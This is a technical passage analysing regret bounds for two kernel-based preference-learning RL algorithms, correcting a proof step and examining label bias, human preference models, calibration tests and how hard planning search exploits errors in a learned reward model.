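PROSTO (Pavlovic et al., May 2026) and UBP2 (Nabail et al., June 2026) both prove regret bounds for agents that learn the reward and the dynamics with kernel models. PROSTO's proof derives a bound on the reward model's error from the preference labels, while UBP2's proof assumes that the reward model is well calibrated.

### The planning objective of UBP2

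At every step, UBP2 plans H steps ahead in its learned dynamics model, executes the first action and plans again. The plan maximises the average, over imagined trajectories, of

Σₜ γᵗ (r̂ + b·w_r + λ·w_d) + γᴴ (q̂ + c·w_q), summed over t = 0 to H − 1

Here r̂ is the estimated reward, and q̂ estimates the total reward the agent will receive after the planned steps. The terms w_r, w_d and w_q measure the uncertainty of the reward, the dynamics and q̂. The multipliers b and λ play the same roles as in the one-episode bound for learned dynamics, and c is the corresponding multiplier for q̂.

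The theorem rests on six assumptions:

- The next state is a continuous function of state and action plus Gaussian noise, and rewards are bounded.
- The dynamics and the reward have bounded norms in known kernel classes.
- The learned reward and dynamics are well calibrated at every state and action.
- In episode n, q̂ is within εₙ of the value that the estimated rewards imply.
- The uncertainty w_q is proportional to the discounted sum of the reward and dynamics uncertainties that lie ahead.
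- The planner finds the exact maximum.

The proof needs w_q to be large enough to keep the plan optimistic, but not so large that the data cannot shrink the bonus fast enough. Nabail and colleagues justify the proportionality with a lemma that bounds the error of the value function by such a sum. The lemma is a good reason to use the sum itself as w_q. But the implementation uses the disagreement within an ensemble of value networks, and the lemma doesn't show that this disagreement is proportional to the sum.

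### From optimism to a rate

The optimism lemma states that, with high probability, the true value of every policy is at most its planning score plus γᴴεₙ. The proof replaces the unknown quantities one at a time:

1. Replace the real dynamics with the learned dynamics. By the simulation lemma, λ times the imagined dynamics widths covers the error.
2. Replace the reward with r̂. Calibration guarantees that b times the imagined reward widths covers the error.
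3. Replace everything after step H with q̂ and its bonus, at a cost of γᴴεₙ.

The planner picks the policy with the highest score, so the regret of an episode is at most the gap between this policy's score and its true value. Summing over episodes gives the published rate:

Regret(N) = O(H³ · √N · (Γ_d^(3/2) + Γ_r^(3/2)) + Σₙ εₙ)

where Γ_d and Γ_r are the information gains of the dynamics and the reward for about N log N observations. Each multiplier is of order √Γ and enters squared, which contributes a factor Γ, and the sum of the widths contributes another √Γ.

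The regret is sublinear only if the value errors εₙ shrink on average. With γ = 0.99 and H = 7, γᴴ is still 0.93, so the planned steps do little to reduce the effect of a bad value estimate. The one-episode bound contains the term 2γᴴεₙ, so a constant error of 0.5 would add 0.93 to the bound in every episode.

An imperfect planner has the same effect. Nabail and colleagues extend the theorem to this case and find that the planning error adds to the regret. They point out that a planner with a fixed computing budget need not become more accurate over time, so the total planning error could grow in proportion to N. If the error shrinks as 1/√n, its total is of order √N and the regret rate does not change.

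The factor H³ is correct for the finite-horizon version of the theorem, which the paper proves first. In the discounted version, λ contains 1/(1 − γ) instead of H, and the sum of widths contributes about one more power of 1/(1 − γ). The proof therefore gives a factor of roughly 1/(1 − γ)³, which is a million for γ = 0.99, whereas H³ is 343 for a planning horizon of 7.

For the sum of discounted widths, the proof uses a result of Sukhija and colleagues in which episodes grow longer as learning proceeds. With γ = 0.99, episode 1,000 would have to last about 690 steps. The UBP2 theorem omits this condition, and the published algorithm resets the environment after a fixed number of steps.

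### Correcting the one-episode bound

The finite-horizon proof contains a mistake, although the final rate survives it. Let Rₙ and Dₙ again be the average sums of reward and dynamics widths along the real trajectories of the chosen policy. Let R̃ₙ be the sum of reward widths along the imagined ones. The published one-episode bound is

regret ≤ (λ² + 2λ) · Dₙ + (b² + b) · Rₙ

To get there, the proof has to replace R̃ₙ with Rₙ. It treats the reward width as a reward, which is valid, and applies the simulation lemma. It then bounds R̃ₙ − Rₙ by b · Rₙ. But the lemma gives a bound of λ · Dₙ for any reward function, because imagined and real trajectories differ only through the dynamics. Sukhija and colleagues use the same argument for the dynamics width and obtain the λ · Dₙ term.

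Suppose a delivery robot's model predicts that it will turn into a yard that no comparison has covered, but the robot slides past the entrance and continues along a familiar street. The reward widths might sum to 1 on the predicted trajectory and 0.05 on the real one. With b = 3, the published step would require the difference between these sums, 0.95, to be at most 3 × 0.05 = 0.15, which is false. The correct limit, λ · Dₙ, is large here because the dynamics model is uncertain about the turn.

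The proof also replaces the estimated reward with the true one without adding the error between them, which is up to b · R̃ₙ. With both corrections, the bound becomes

regret ≤ (λ² + 2λ + 2bλ) · Dₙ + 2b · Rₙ

This is the bound derived earlier for any planner that adds reward and dynamics bonuses. If b is no larger than λ, it is at most three times the published bound.

To sum it over episodes, we use that λ is of order H√Γ_d and b of order √Γ_r, and that the two sums of widths are of order H√(NΓ_d) and H√(NΓ_r). The result is

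Regret(N) = O(√N · (H³Γ_d^(3/2) + H²Γ_d√Γ_r + HΓ_r))

The middle term is never larger than the published rate, because Γ_d√Γ_r is at most Γ_d^(3/2) + Γ_r^(3/2). The published rate is therefore valid, and the corrected one is tighter. With H = 10, Γ_d = 20 and Γ_r = 30, the published expression is about 254,000√N and the corrected one about 101,000√N, ignoring constants. The same repair works for the discounted theorem, since the bonus for q̂ adds only terms of the same order.

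The correction matters most when the dynamics are simple and the reward is complex. For example, with linear dynamics and a reward from a Matérn class with smoothness 2.5 and four input coordinates, the published rate is N^1.17, which grows faster than N and so guarantees nothing. The corrected rate is N^0.94.

### Assuming a calibrated reward model

In the theory, UBP2 fits a Gaussian process to the reward, as it does to the dynamics. The lemma used to show that such a model is well calibrated requires noisy measurements of the function itself. The agent has these for the dynamics, because it observes every next state, but for the reward it has only comparisons between segments.

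Nabail and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not make the role of preference learning explicit. They point out that Zhan and colleagues could trace the error from labels to values because the reward in that work is linear in known features, and argue that doing this for general rewards would need further assumptions about the reward model and how fast it converges. They prefer a result that isolates planning. Their proof uses only two properties of the reward model: its widths are valid, and their sum over all episodes grows slowly. Numerical observations of the reward would provide both.

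The first property can be achieved with preference labels, because the reward lemma in the PROSTO proof gives a valid confidence width for every single step. The width's multiplier contains the inverse-slope constant κ, so b would contain κ too. The corrected bound is linear in b, whereas the published one contains b². For return differences of up to 10, κ would multiply the corrected bound by about 22,000 and the published one by about 485 million.

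The second property can fail. Suppose an episode has two steps and the agent either enters room A, where it can pick one of two actions, or room B, where only one action is available. Each step has its own unknown reward, and the judge compares whole episodes. After unlimited comparisons, the agent knows every difference in return exactly, but it still can't tell how a return divides between the two steps. If the widths of single steps start at 1, they never fall below these values:

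| Episode | Width on entering | Width of the action | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room A, either action | 0.85 | 0.65 | 1.50 |
| Room B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.69 |

With b = 3, room B keeps an extra bonus of 0.57 forever. If the better episode through room A is worth 0.5 more, an agent that adds up single-step bonuses still chooses room B every time. Its regret then grows in proportion to N even though it has nothing left to learn about returns.

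UBP2 compares short segments from different parts of an episode, which distinguishes the rewards of individual steps better than comparing whole episodes does. Its implementation stops collecting labels when the budget runs out, after which no new data reduce the reward widths. Deriving the guarantee from labels would require replacing the single-step reward bonus with a measure of uncertainty about return differences, which PROSTO uses.

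### Regret in a proxy reward

The UBP2 theorem measures regret under a proxy reward that would produce the same preferences as the true one. Whether this is also regret under the true reward depends on what "the same preferences" means.

If the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model with a known noise level, and the proxy matches every preference probability, regret under the proxy usually equals regret under the true reward. Comparisons between segments of equal length determine the reward only up to an additive constant, which shifts every policy's discounted value by the same amount. If the noise level is unknown, the reward's scale is also undetermined, but regret is still sublinear under both rewards or under neither.

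The equivalence no longer holds if the proxy only has to rank segments correctly. The labels from the earlier judge, who never errs, fit two reward functions. The first assigns the risky action a reward of −0.25, the second assigns it 0.25, and both assign the safe action 0. If the first is the true reward and the second is the proxy, an agent with zero proxy regret takes the risky action and loses 0.25 of true reward per episode, or 250 over 1,000 episodes.

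Discounting creates another gap, because the label model sums a segment's rewards without discounting, while the regret is discounted. In the earlier table with two rooms and two actions in each, the proxy added a bonus for entering room A and subtracted it at the next step. If the bonus is 20 and γ is 0.9, every undiscounted return is still correct, but the best discounted return through room A appears to be 4.7 instead of 2.7. The best discounted return through room B is 3.7, so the agent chooses room A and loses 1 per episode. Comparing short segments from anywhere in an episode rules out most proxies of this kind, because a segment that starts inside room A leaves out the bonus for entering.

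The theorem therefore bounds true regret only if the proxy matches preference probabilities, not just rankings, on enough different segments to exclude such cases.

### How PROSTO works

PROSTO covers undiscounted episodes of H steps. It assumes that the reward and the transition probabilities both have bounded norm in the function space of one known kernel. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν and d input coordinates, the jth eigenvalue decays as j^(−p), where p = 1 + 2ν/d. The eigenvalues measure the weight on successively finer detail, so a larger p means an easier problem.

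In each round, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. It fits the reward by kernel logistic regression on the difference between the summed features of the two trajectories in each past pair, with a penalty of τ times the squared norm.
2. It draws two independent noise functions from a Gaussian process and adds each to the fitted reward, which gives two noisy rewards.
3. For each noisy reward, it works backwards from the last step. It predicts the value of the next state by kernel regression with penalty λ, adds a bonus for uncertainty about the dynamics, and clips the total to a fixed range.
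4. It runs the two resulting policies from the same starting state, and the judge compares the trajectories.

The dynamics get a bonus because the agent observes every transition, which shrinks the single-step widths. The reward gets noise because each label compares two whole trajectories, and the agent cannot know in advance which trajectories it will produce. As in the earlier algorithm for linear environments, the noise in a return difference is proportional to the confidence width of that difference. In the example with rooms A and B, the noise would have no lasting effect on the choice, because the width of the difference between the two rooms tends to zero.

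The linear algorithm compared each policy with the one from the previous round. PROSTO compares two new policies that differ only in their noise, so a regret bound for one also holds for the other. The proof of optimism again relies on independence between the partner's policy and the first policy's noise, given the past data. With probability at least about 0.16, the noise is large enough that the first policy's planned lead over its partner is at least the best policy's true lead, apart from a small approximation error. Extending this to every round multiplies the bound by at most about 13.

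### From a wrong label to regret

Let x be the feature difference between two trajectories, and let W be τI plus the sum of xxᵀ over past pairs. With high probability, the fitted reward's error in the return difference is at most β_r times the norm of x with respect to W⁻¹, where β_r is roughly

3Hκ · (√Γ̄ + √τ)

and Γ̄ is the information gain of the comparisons. As in the earlier confidence widths, √Γ̄ comes from the label noise, √τ from the penalty and κ from undoing the link function.

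The exploration noise adds an error of the same kind. The policy depends on its own noise, so the proof has to bound the noise for all trajectories at once, and this costs a further factor of about √(dH). The elliptical potential argument then limits the sum of the norms to √(2NΓ̄). Multiplying these together, the labels contribute regret of order

κ · H · √(dH) · (√Γ̄ + √τ) · √(NΓ̄)

Label errors also affect the regret through the dynamics. A poorly known reward widens the range of estimated values, and the regression that predicts the next state's value becomes less precise in proportion to this range. Estimated values are clipped at the number of remaining steps times a factor that contains Hκ, so κ also multiplies the dynamics part of the bound. For H = 10, this limit lets estimated values reach tens of millions, although no true return exceeds 10. κ does not appear anywhere in UBP2,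 because whatever it would contribute is included in the assumed multiplier b.

### Tuning the regularisers and the mesh

The regression for the dynamics predicts values that the agent computed from the same data. The confidence width must therefore be large enough for every value function the algorithm could produce, not only for one fixed in advance, so it depends on the covering number of these functions at accuracy ε (the mesh).

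In a linear model, making the mesh extremely fine adds little to the logarithm of the covering number. In the kernel model, that logarithm grows as ε^(−4/(p − 1)). With ν = 2.5 and 20 coordinates, p is 1.25, so halving the mesh size ε multiplies the logarithm by about 65,000.

The noise makes the covering harder because draws from a Gaussian process almost surely lie outside its kernel class, so the usual covering results do not apply to them. Pavlovic and colleagues use a theorem about Gaussian processes to show that nearly all draws lie within ε of some function of moderate norm. They then show that collecting data can only make the noise easier to cover, apart from a scale factor of β_r/√τ.

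They set the penalties and the mesh, up to logarithms, to

- τ = H² · N^(2/(p+1))
- λ = N^(2/(p+1))
- ε = H²κ · N^(−(p−1)/(2(p+1)))

With these choices, the parts of the dynamics error that come from the size of the cover, the bias of the penalty and the coarseness of the mesh all grow as N^(1/(p+1)). For example, with p = 2 and a million episodes, λ is 10,000. Compared with λ = 1, this lowers the information gain from about 1,000 to 10 and adds a bias of about √λ = 100.

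The resulting bound is, up to logarithmic factors,

Regret(N) = κ · max(H^2.5 · N^(1 − (p−1)²/(2p(p+1))), H³ · N^(1 − (p−1)/(2(p+1))))

The first power of N is always larger, and its exponent is below 1 whenever p is above 1, which holds for every Matérn kernel. Adding up the paper's dynamics bonuses gives H³ in that term as well. One line of the tuning step also omits a factor of one half in an exponent, but the full expression gives the stated power of N.

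Predicting the values of next states determines the exponent in the regret bound, while the labels mainly add the constant κ. If we chose τ only to minimise the labels' part of the regret, that part would grow as N^(1/2 + 1/(p+1)). For ν = 2.5 and five coordinates, this is N^0.83, while the full bound is N^0.92.

That constant is large. Ignoring numerical constants and logarithms, the bound in the easiest case below, with one coordinate, becomes smaller than the largest possible loss after about 64,000 episodes for H = 2 and about 4 × 10¹⁹ episodes for H = 10.

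### The two rates for Matérn kernels

If the reward and the dynamics have the same smoothness, the UBP2 exponent is 1/2 + 3/(2p). The correction to the proof does not change this exponent, because the dynamics term dominates. The PROSTO exponent is smaller by 2/(p(p+1)). The next table gives both exponents for ν = 2.5, along with the factor by which the number of episodes must grow to halve the average regret.

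| Input coordinates | UBP2 | PROSTO | Episodes to halve, UBP2 | Episodes to halve, PROSTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N^0.75 | N^0.70 | 16 times | 10 times |
| 2 | N^0.93 | N^0.80 | 16,000 times | 33 times |
| 3 | N^1.06 | N^0.86 | no guarantee | 130 times |
| 5 | N^1.25 | N^0.92 | no guarantee | 4,100 times |
| 10 | N^1.50 | N^0.97 | no guarantee | a billion times |

An exponent of 1 or more gives no guarantee, because regret grows at most in proportion to N. The coordinates include both states and actions, so the second row is the first that applies to a control problem with at least one state coordinate and one action coordinate.

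The UBP2 bound is sublinear only if d is below ν. Nabail and colleagues note that this condition may be too conservative, since other methods learn Matérn functions under weaker ones. PROSTO has the better exponent, even though it learns from harder feedback, because its regularisation penalties grow with N, while UBP2 keeps the regulariser equal to the noise variance. The UBP2 analysis could probably adopt growing penalties for the dynamics model.

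The difference disappears for very smooth kernels. With the RBF kernel, the UBP2 rate is √N times a power of log N. Pavlovic and colleagues state that their method also applies to this kernel, and the exponent in their rate tends to 1/2 as p grows.

### How far the rates are comparable

The two theorems describe different problems:

| | UBP2 | PROSTO |
|---|---|---|
| Reward error | assumed | derived from labels |
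| Next state | smooth function plus Gaussian or other light-tailed noise | transition probabilities smooth in state and action |
| Regret | discounted, in a proxy reward, one policy per episode | undiscounted, in the true reward, average of two policies |
| Extra error terms | value estimate and planner | none |
| Planning | exact maximum assumed | polynomial in N |

Each round of PROSTO uses two trajectories, so for the same number of trajectories it runs half as many rounds as UBP2, which changes the bound only by a constant factor. The definition of regret matters more. PROSTO's regret counts both policies, so both must be good, while UBP2's regret counts only one. PROSTO's bound is stronger for this reason, and also because it measures regret in the reward that generates the labels.

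UBP2 and PROSTO each cover some dynamics that the other does not. The main UBP2 theorem assumes that the next state is a function of the current state and action plus Gaussian noise. This function must have a bounded kernel norm, but it can send nearby states to clearly different places. Nabail and colleagues prove the same rate for other noise with similarly light tails, but for that result they also assume Lipschitz continuity and the discounted stability condition discussed earlier. PROSTO does not require additive noise, but the probability of each next state must change smoothly with the current state and action.

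PROSTO also limits the norm of these transition functions to 1. Taken literally, this means a probability density could never exceed 1, so in a unit cube the next state would be uniformly distributed whatever the agent does. For continuous states, the limit therefore has to stand for a larger constant, which would enter the bound. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 in four coordinates has a peak density of about 250 and would need a constant at least that large.

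Computation limits both results. The UBP2 theorem assumes an exact solution to a planning problem that is generally not convex, and the implementation approximates it by sampling action sequences. PROSTO runs in time polynomial in N, unlike earlier methods with sublinear regret for rough Matérn kernels. But drawing its noise on a fine enough grid takes on the order of N^(6d) operations when ν is at least 1, or 10³⁶ operations with three coordinates and 100 episodes.

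Pavlovic and colleagues tested PROSTO in a small simulated environment with two state coordinates and one action coordinate, with standard nonlinear test functions as rewards. Average regret fell towards zero, and cumulative regret stayed below a curve with the predicted exponent and no constant in front. The large factors of κ and H in the theorem therefore seem to come mostly from the proof, at least in an environment this simple.

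## Checking the assumptions on a real system

### Biased labels

Most of the theorems so far assume that all labels come from one judge with one reward function. Real labels come from several annotators, and sometimes from other models, each with lasting habits such as a taste for longer answers. Shi and colleagues allow for this. In their setting, M sources label every comparison, and each source's preference probability may differ from that of an ideal judge. For any one source, these differences add up to at most ω over all N episodes. If the dynamics are known and the reward is linear, regret is of order

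√(N/M) + ω

up to logarithmic factors and the number of features. They also prove a matching lower bound: for every algorithm there is an environment where regret is at least of the order of the larger term.

With N = 10,000, M = 4 and ω = 200, each source is off by up to 2 percentage points on average. The first term is 50 and the second is 200, for a total of 250, or 0.025 per episode. Regret here is lost preference probability, at most 1 per episode. Using 100 sources instead of four would lower the total only to 210. Extra sources help most while ω is below √(N/M), which is 50 for four sources, or an average bias of half a percentage point.

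A small example shows why the ω term is unavoidable. Suppose one action beats the reference with probability 0.52 and another with probability 0.5, and every source labels by tossing a fair coin. Each source's label probability is off by at most 0.02, so the total bias is at most 200, but the labels contain no information about which action is better. On average, the agent picks the worse action half of the time, for a regret of 0.02 × 5,000 = 100.

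Ignoring the bias can be far more expensive. Suppose the agent gives all labels equal weight and uses confidence widths that allow only for random noise. Shi and colleagues show that its regret can then be of order min(ω√N, N). In the example, ω√N is 20,000, so the minimum is N = 10,000, the largest regret possible. The bias shifts the fit until the true preference function lies outside the confidence set, and optimism then keeps sending the agent in the wrong direction. (The central step of the proof, a lower bound for bandits with corrupted feedback, comes from earlier work.)

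Their algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to comparisons the model was very uncertain about, since a biased label on those comparisons changes the fit most. But the user has to supply an upper limit on ω, and the theorem guarantees nothing if that limit is too low.

Nobody can measure ω directly because the ideal judge doesn't exist, but disagreement between sources gives a lower limit. If two sources' preference probabilities differ by 0.04 on average, at least one of them is off by 0.02 or more on average, so ω is at least 200 after 10,000 episodes. Agreement is only weak evidence that ω is small, because the sources may share a bias. If a bias never fades, ω grows in proportion to N, and no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret against the ideal judge.

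When the dynamics are unknown, the bound has another term of order √(H²d³N), where d is the number of transition features. For H = 10 and d = 5, this term is about 11,000, which is more than the largest possible regret. Extra sources don't reduce it, because they label the same trajectories and so add no transitions.

### Judging decisions instead of rewards

The Bradley–Terry model for trajectories assumes that people compare sums of rewards. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose that people instead compare the quality of the decisions, measured by each segment's own regret. This regret is the value lost by not acting optimally during the segment. In a deterministic environment, it equals the best value from the starting state minus the sum of the rewards collected and the best value from the final state.

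Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 and the goal is five steps away. One segment moves two steps towards the goal and another moves two steps away. Both have return −2, so the usual model predicts that each is equally likely to be preferred. The first segment has regret 0 and the second has regret 4, so the regret model predicts that the first is preferred with probability 0.98.

Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who had first learned the rules and payoffs of a grid-based delivery game. The average test loss was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, against 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 0.54 and 0.57 for the observed choice, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The regret model predicted choices better, but both models left most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

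With 18 to 90 labels, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model did, and with about 180 or more, both always did. But Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than a random policy without it.

The wrong preference model can still lead to the right policy. If people judge by regret but the agent fits their choices as sums of rewards, the fitted reward of a step is its advantage, the negative of its regret. In expectation, the advantages of a policy π over a whole episode sum to V(π) − V⋆. Every policy's value therefore shifts by the same constant, −V⋆, so an agent that plans over whole episodes has the same cumulative regret as it would with the true reward.

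This argument holds only if the reward class contains the advantage function, which can be much more complex than the reward. In the example, the reward is −1 everywhere, while the advantage depends on the shortest path from every position. The complexity terms in the regret bound must therefore be those of this larger class.

The regret guarantee also requires episodes of fixed length. Comparisons between segments of equal length can't determine a constant added to the reward at every step, so the fitted reward could be +1 per step when the true reward is −1. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the best plan under that fitted reward is to avoid the goal forever. Knox and colleagues found that the summed-reward model did catastrophically badly on such tasks unless they corrected for this. The usual remedy is to make every episode the same length.

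### Labellers' expectations of the agent

Someone who judges a segment by where it leads has to imagine what the agent will do next. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's expectations of the agent affect their preferences. They showed some participants a video of a self-driving car driving well and others a video of it crashing, then asked everyone to compare pairs of clips of legal driving. People who had seen the crash chose the more cautious clip more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video.

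The calculation above still works if labellers expect the agent to continue with some fixed policy π′, because the fitted advantages then average V(π) − V(π′), which again shifts every policy's value by the same amount. But if labellers' expectations change as they watch the agent improve, they will judge the same segment differently in episode 1,000 than in episode 10, so no single reward function fits all their labels.

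It can also start when the agent doesn't plan. In a simulated grid world, Dandekar and colleagues trained policies directly from preferences. An agent that could act perfectly earned 7.92 on average when the labeller expected it to do so, and 3.47 when the labeller expected half of its actions to be random. They recommend showing labellers typical recordings of the current policy. This makes the labellers' expectations more accurate, but repeating it during training makes older labels out of date.

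If the environment is deterministic, comparing complete episodes from the same starting state avoids both problems, because labellers don't have to imagine what happens next and the regret model reduces to summed reward. But returns differ more between complete episodes, so more comparisons fall near the flat ends of the logistic curve.

### Preferences that no reward explains

Preferences can also run in a circle, with A usually beating B, B beating C and C beating A. No reward function can produce this. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, prove regret bounds for a model that allows it:

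P(a beats b) = σ(φ(a)ᵀ Θ φ(b))

Here φ gives the features of an option, and Θ is an unknown matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ, so swapping the options turns P into 1 − P. If A, B and C have two features each and are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1, a suitable Θ makes each option beat the next with probability 0.70.

This model may have no best option, so the agent aims for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no opponent beats more than half of the time. In the example, that means picking each option with probability one third. Regret is how far the policy's win rate against its strongest opponent falls below one half, after a penalty that keeps policies from becoming extreme. Lee and colleagues show that this shortfall is at most proportional to the square of the error in Θ. If the features vary enough, regret then grows only as (log N)².

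The result covers one decision per round. *Human-in-the-loop*, which also does without a reward function, covers longer episodes.

Having several people label all three pairs of the same three trajectories can show whether a system needs this generality. Noise alone produces some circular preferences, but under the Bradley–Terry model the two directions around the circle are equally likely, whatever the returns, because the differences in return around a circle add up to zero. In the example, one direction has probability 0.34 and the other 0.03. An imbalance like this rules out the Bradley–Terry model, though another link function might still fit.

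### Ensemble disagreement

Even with perfect labels, the proofs require confidence widths at least as large as the true error. UBP2 estimates uncertainty from an ensemble of neural networks, and Nabail and colleagues acknowledge that a finite ensemble may not be as well calibrated as a Gaussian process. The networks share an architecture and learn from the same labels, so they can all extrapolate in the same wrong way in a region that no comparison covers. Their disagreement then underestimates the error.

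A second gap between the theorem and the implementation is how the multipliers of the widths are set. In the theorem, they have to be large enough for the widths to hold with high probability. The implementation raises a multiplier when the current policy visits actions that are less uncertain than those visited by a slowly updated copy of it, and lowers the multiplier when they are more uncertain. This rule regulates how much the agent explores, but it does not depend on how often the widths are wrong.

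### What a hard search does to a learned reward

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured what happens when a planner searches against a reward model whose errors nobody has bounded. At each step, their planner draws 256 action sequences of 20 steps around the plan of a cloned policy, which imitates example behaviour. It scores each sequence with the learned reward and executes the first action of a weighted average. The weights are fairly even at a temperature of 3, while at 0.01 nearly all the weight goes to the top-scoring sequences. The planner uses the true simulator, so the learned reward is the only model that can be wrong.

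The reward models for the two walking robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, learned from 2,000 crowd-labelled pairs. For the robot-arm tasks, a program supplied noisy Bradley–Terry labels, and Bakshi and Bose also labelled pairs without seeing the returns. The table gives average true returns.

| Task and labels | Cloned policy | Hard search, true reward | Gentle search, learned reward | Hard search, learned reward |
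|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd | 412 | 980 | 480 | 262 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd | 502 | 396 | 468 | 356 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 | 1,090 | 707 | 504 |
| Drawer, 300 human | 898 | 1,090 | 851 | 216 |
| Plate slide, 500 synthetic | 1,111 | 1,139 | 950 | 436 |

In all five rows, searching harder against the learned reward lowered the true return. With the human labels, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, while the cloned policy always opened it. More labels sometimes helped. With 2,000 synthetic labels, hard search became safe on the drawer (948) but not on the plate slide (319). On a window-opening task, search helped with every number of labels tested.

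The human labels were the most accurate. They agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs that the labeller could decide, and the model trained on them predicted 97% of held-out labels. Their weakness seems to be the 55 pairs that the labeller could not tell apart. Hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs when Bakshi and Bose ordered all 300 pairs by true return, but never when they kept only the decided pairs in their true order. The planner has to choose between very similar plans, so the order of close pairs matters most.

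In their theory, search magnifies the reward model's errors. If the planner averages the best k of the 256 plans, the true gain can differ from the predicted gain by up to σₑ · √(256/k − 1), where σₑ is the standard deviation of the reward model's error across all 256 plans. The square-root factor is about 1.7 for the best 64 plans and about 16 for the single best plan.

### Testing coverage

This problem does not show up in accuracy on held-out labels. The reward model trained on 500 synthetic drawer labels predicted 88% of held-out labels correctly, but its scores for the planner's candidate plans had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true returns. If the scores and returns are roughly normal, it orders about 52% of pairs of plans correctly. The Hopper model looked much worse on its training data, with a correlation of 0.08 for single steps, but reached 0.66 on the candidate plans.

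A useful test therefore has to compare the model's errors with its stated widths, and on several sets of trajectories. Labels are only zeros and ones, so they don't show the true probability P for a pair. But if two people label the same pair independently, with labels o₁ and o₂, then

average of (o₁ − P̂)(o₂ − P̂) = (P − P̂)²

because the noise in the two labels is independent and cancels on average. Averaging the product over many held-out pairs estimates the mean squared error, which should not exceed the mean squared width. If the estimate is 0.03 and the widths are all 0.1, the typical error is about 0.17 and the widths are too narrow. With 1,000 pairs near probability 0.5, the estimate is uncertain by about 0.016, so the test can detect typical errors above roughly 0.13. It can't detect a bias that all labellers share.

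One should then run the same test on trajectories from the current policy and on plans that the planner rejected. In a simulator with a known reward, one can skip the labels and count how often the true reward difference lies within the stated width. Bakshi and Bose ran a related check on the planner's candidates and found that ensemble disagreement understated the spread of the error by a factor of up to 2.8.

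A model can pass such a test without being well calibrated in the sense of the theorems. If 300 randomly chosen plans all pass, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of plans would fail. But UBP2's planner scores 512 plans in each of six iterations, or about 3,000 per step. If 1% of them fail, that is about 30 plans, enough for the search to find an overestimated one.

### Recalibration and its limits

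The simplest correction divides all predicted return differences by a constant, chosen so that the probabilities fit held-out labels. This can correct overconfidence, but it leaves the order of the trajectories unchanged, so a greedy agent makes the same choices. Another correction multiplies all widths by a constant until they cover a target share of held-out errors, such as 95%. It doesn't help on inputs where the ensemble members agree on the wrong value, because their disagreement is zero and stays zero after multiplication.

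Recalibration of the kind that Ganguly and colleagues mention for neural networks also depends on the data used for it. Suppose 950 of a delivery robot's 1,000 test comparisons concern streets and 50 concern the canal path. The recalibrated widths can reach 95% coverage overall even if they are wrong for all 50 canal path comparisons. If the next policy always takes that path, coverage falls to zero. Reweighting the test data helps only if they contain enough cases of the new kind. For example, a planner that always executes the best of 256 plans would have chosen only about four of 1,000 random plans.

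Refitting the constant after every batch can keep average coverage near 95% over time, but this does not guarantee sublinear regret. If the agent loses a fixed amount in each of the remaining 5% of episodes, regret grows in proportion to N.

Bakshi and Bose calibrate the strength of the search instead of the widths. They take 100 pairs of the planner's own candidate plans, rank them by true return, and compute the share c that the reward model orders correctly. From this they estimate the correlation as sin(π(c − 1/2)), which is 0.31 for c = 0.6 and 0.95 for c = 0.9. The lower the correlation, the more evenly the planner weights its plans, and it stops searching if the correlation is zero or negative. On the drawer and the plate slide, this method kept 86–94% of the cloned policy's return, and every run succeeded. It was too cautious on the window task, where search helps.

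Someone who did not label the training data has to rank the 100 pairs. When the same person did both, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs, compared with all 10 when a second person ranked the pairs. Correcting for the roughly 70% of pairs that both people called ties also raised the first person's result to 10 of 10.

Labelling the planner's own trajectories helped most. Bakshi and Bose trained a model on 250 ordinary drawer pairs, planned with it, and collected another 250 labels on the resulting trajectories. Hard search then reached a return of 834, compared with 504 when all 500 labels were ordinary. This is the loop in the regret proofs, where the agent's mistakes become its next training data. An optimistic planner modelled on UBP2, but without new labels, opened the drawer in only 2 of 10 runs and never succeeded on the plate slide. It collapsed even when they removed the optimism,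 so the combination of fixed labels and hard search seems to be the cause.

### UBP2 on ten robot tasks

Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten tasks from Meta-World, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm opens doors, presses buttons and moves objects. Each run lasted a million steps and had a budget of 500 to 10,000 labels, depending on the task. They used 5 to 15 random seeds. The score is the success rate averaged over all of training, so faster learning raises the score. UBP2 averaged 76.1%, compared with 60.8% for RUNE and 61.6% for MRN, two methods without a dynamics model.

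They also switched off parts of the method, with five seeds for each version:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 76.1 |
| No reward bonus | 75.5 |
| No value bonus | 74.3 |
| No dynamics bonus | 69.8 |
| No optimistic choice of queries | 69.3 |
| None of the four | 62.6 |

Optimism as a whole clearly helps. The gain is largest on harder tasks such as Drawer Open, where success rises from 43.7% to 77.7%, but it is less than one point on Door Unlock. The proof requires the reward bonus to keep the plan optimistic, yet removing it lowers performance by only 0.6 points, well within the noise for five seeds. The choice of queries, which does not appear in the theorem, makes a much larger difference.

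The published rule for choosing queries is also theoretically odd. It ranks pairs by the average predicted probability that the first segment wins, plus the ensemble's standard deviation. A pair with probability 0.95 and deviation 0.02 scores 0.97 and ranks above a pair with probability 0.5 and deviation 0.3, which scores 0.8, although a label for the second pair would usually teach the agent more. A possible explanation is that the rule favours pairs that contain a good segment, and the reward model most needs to be accurate about good behaviour.

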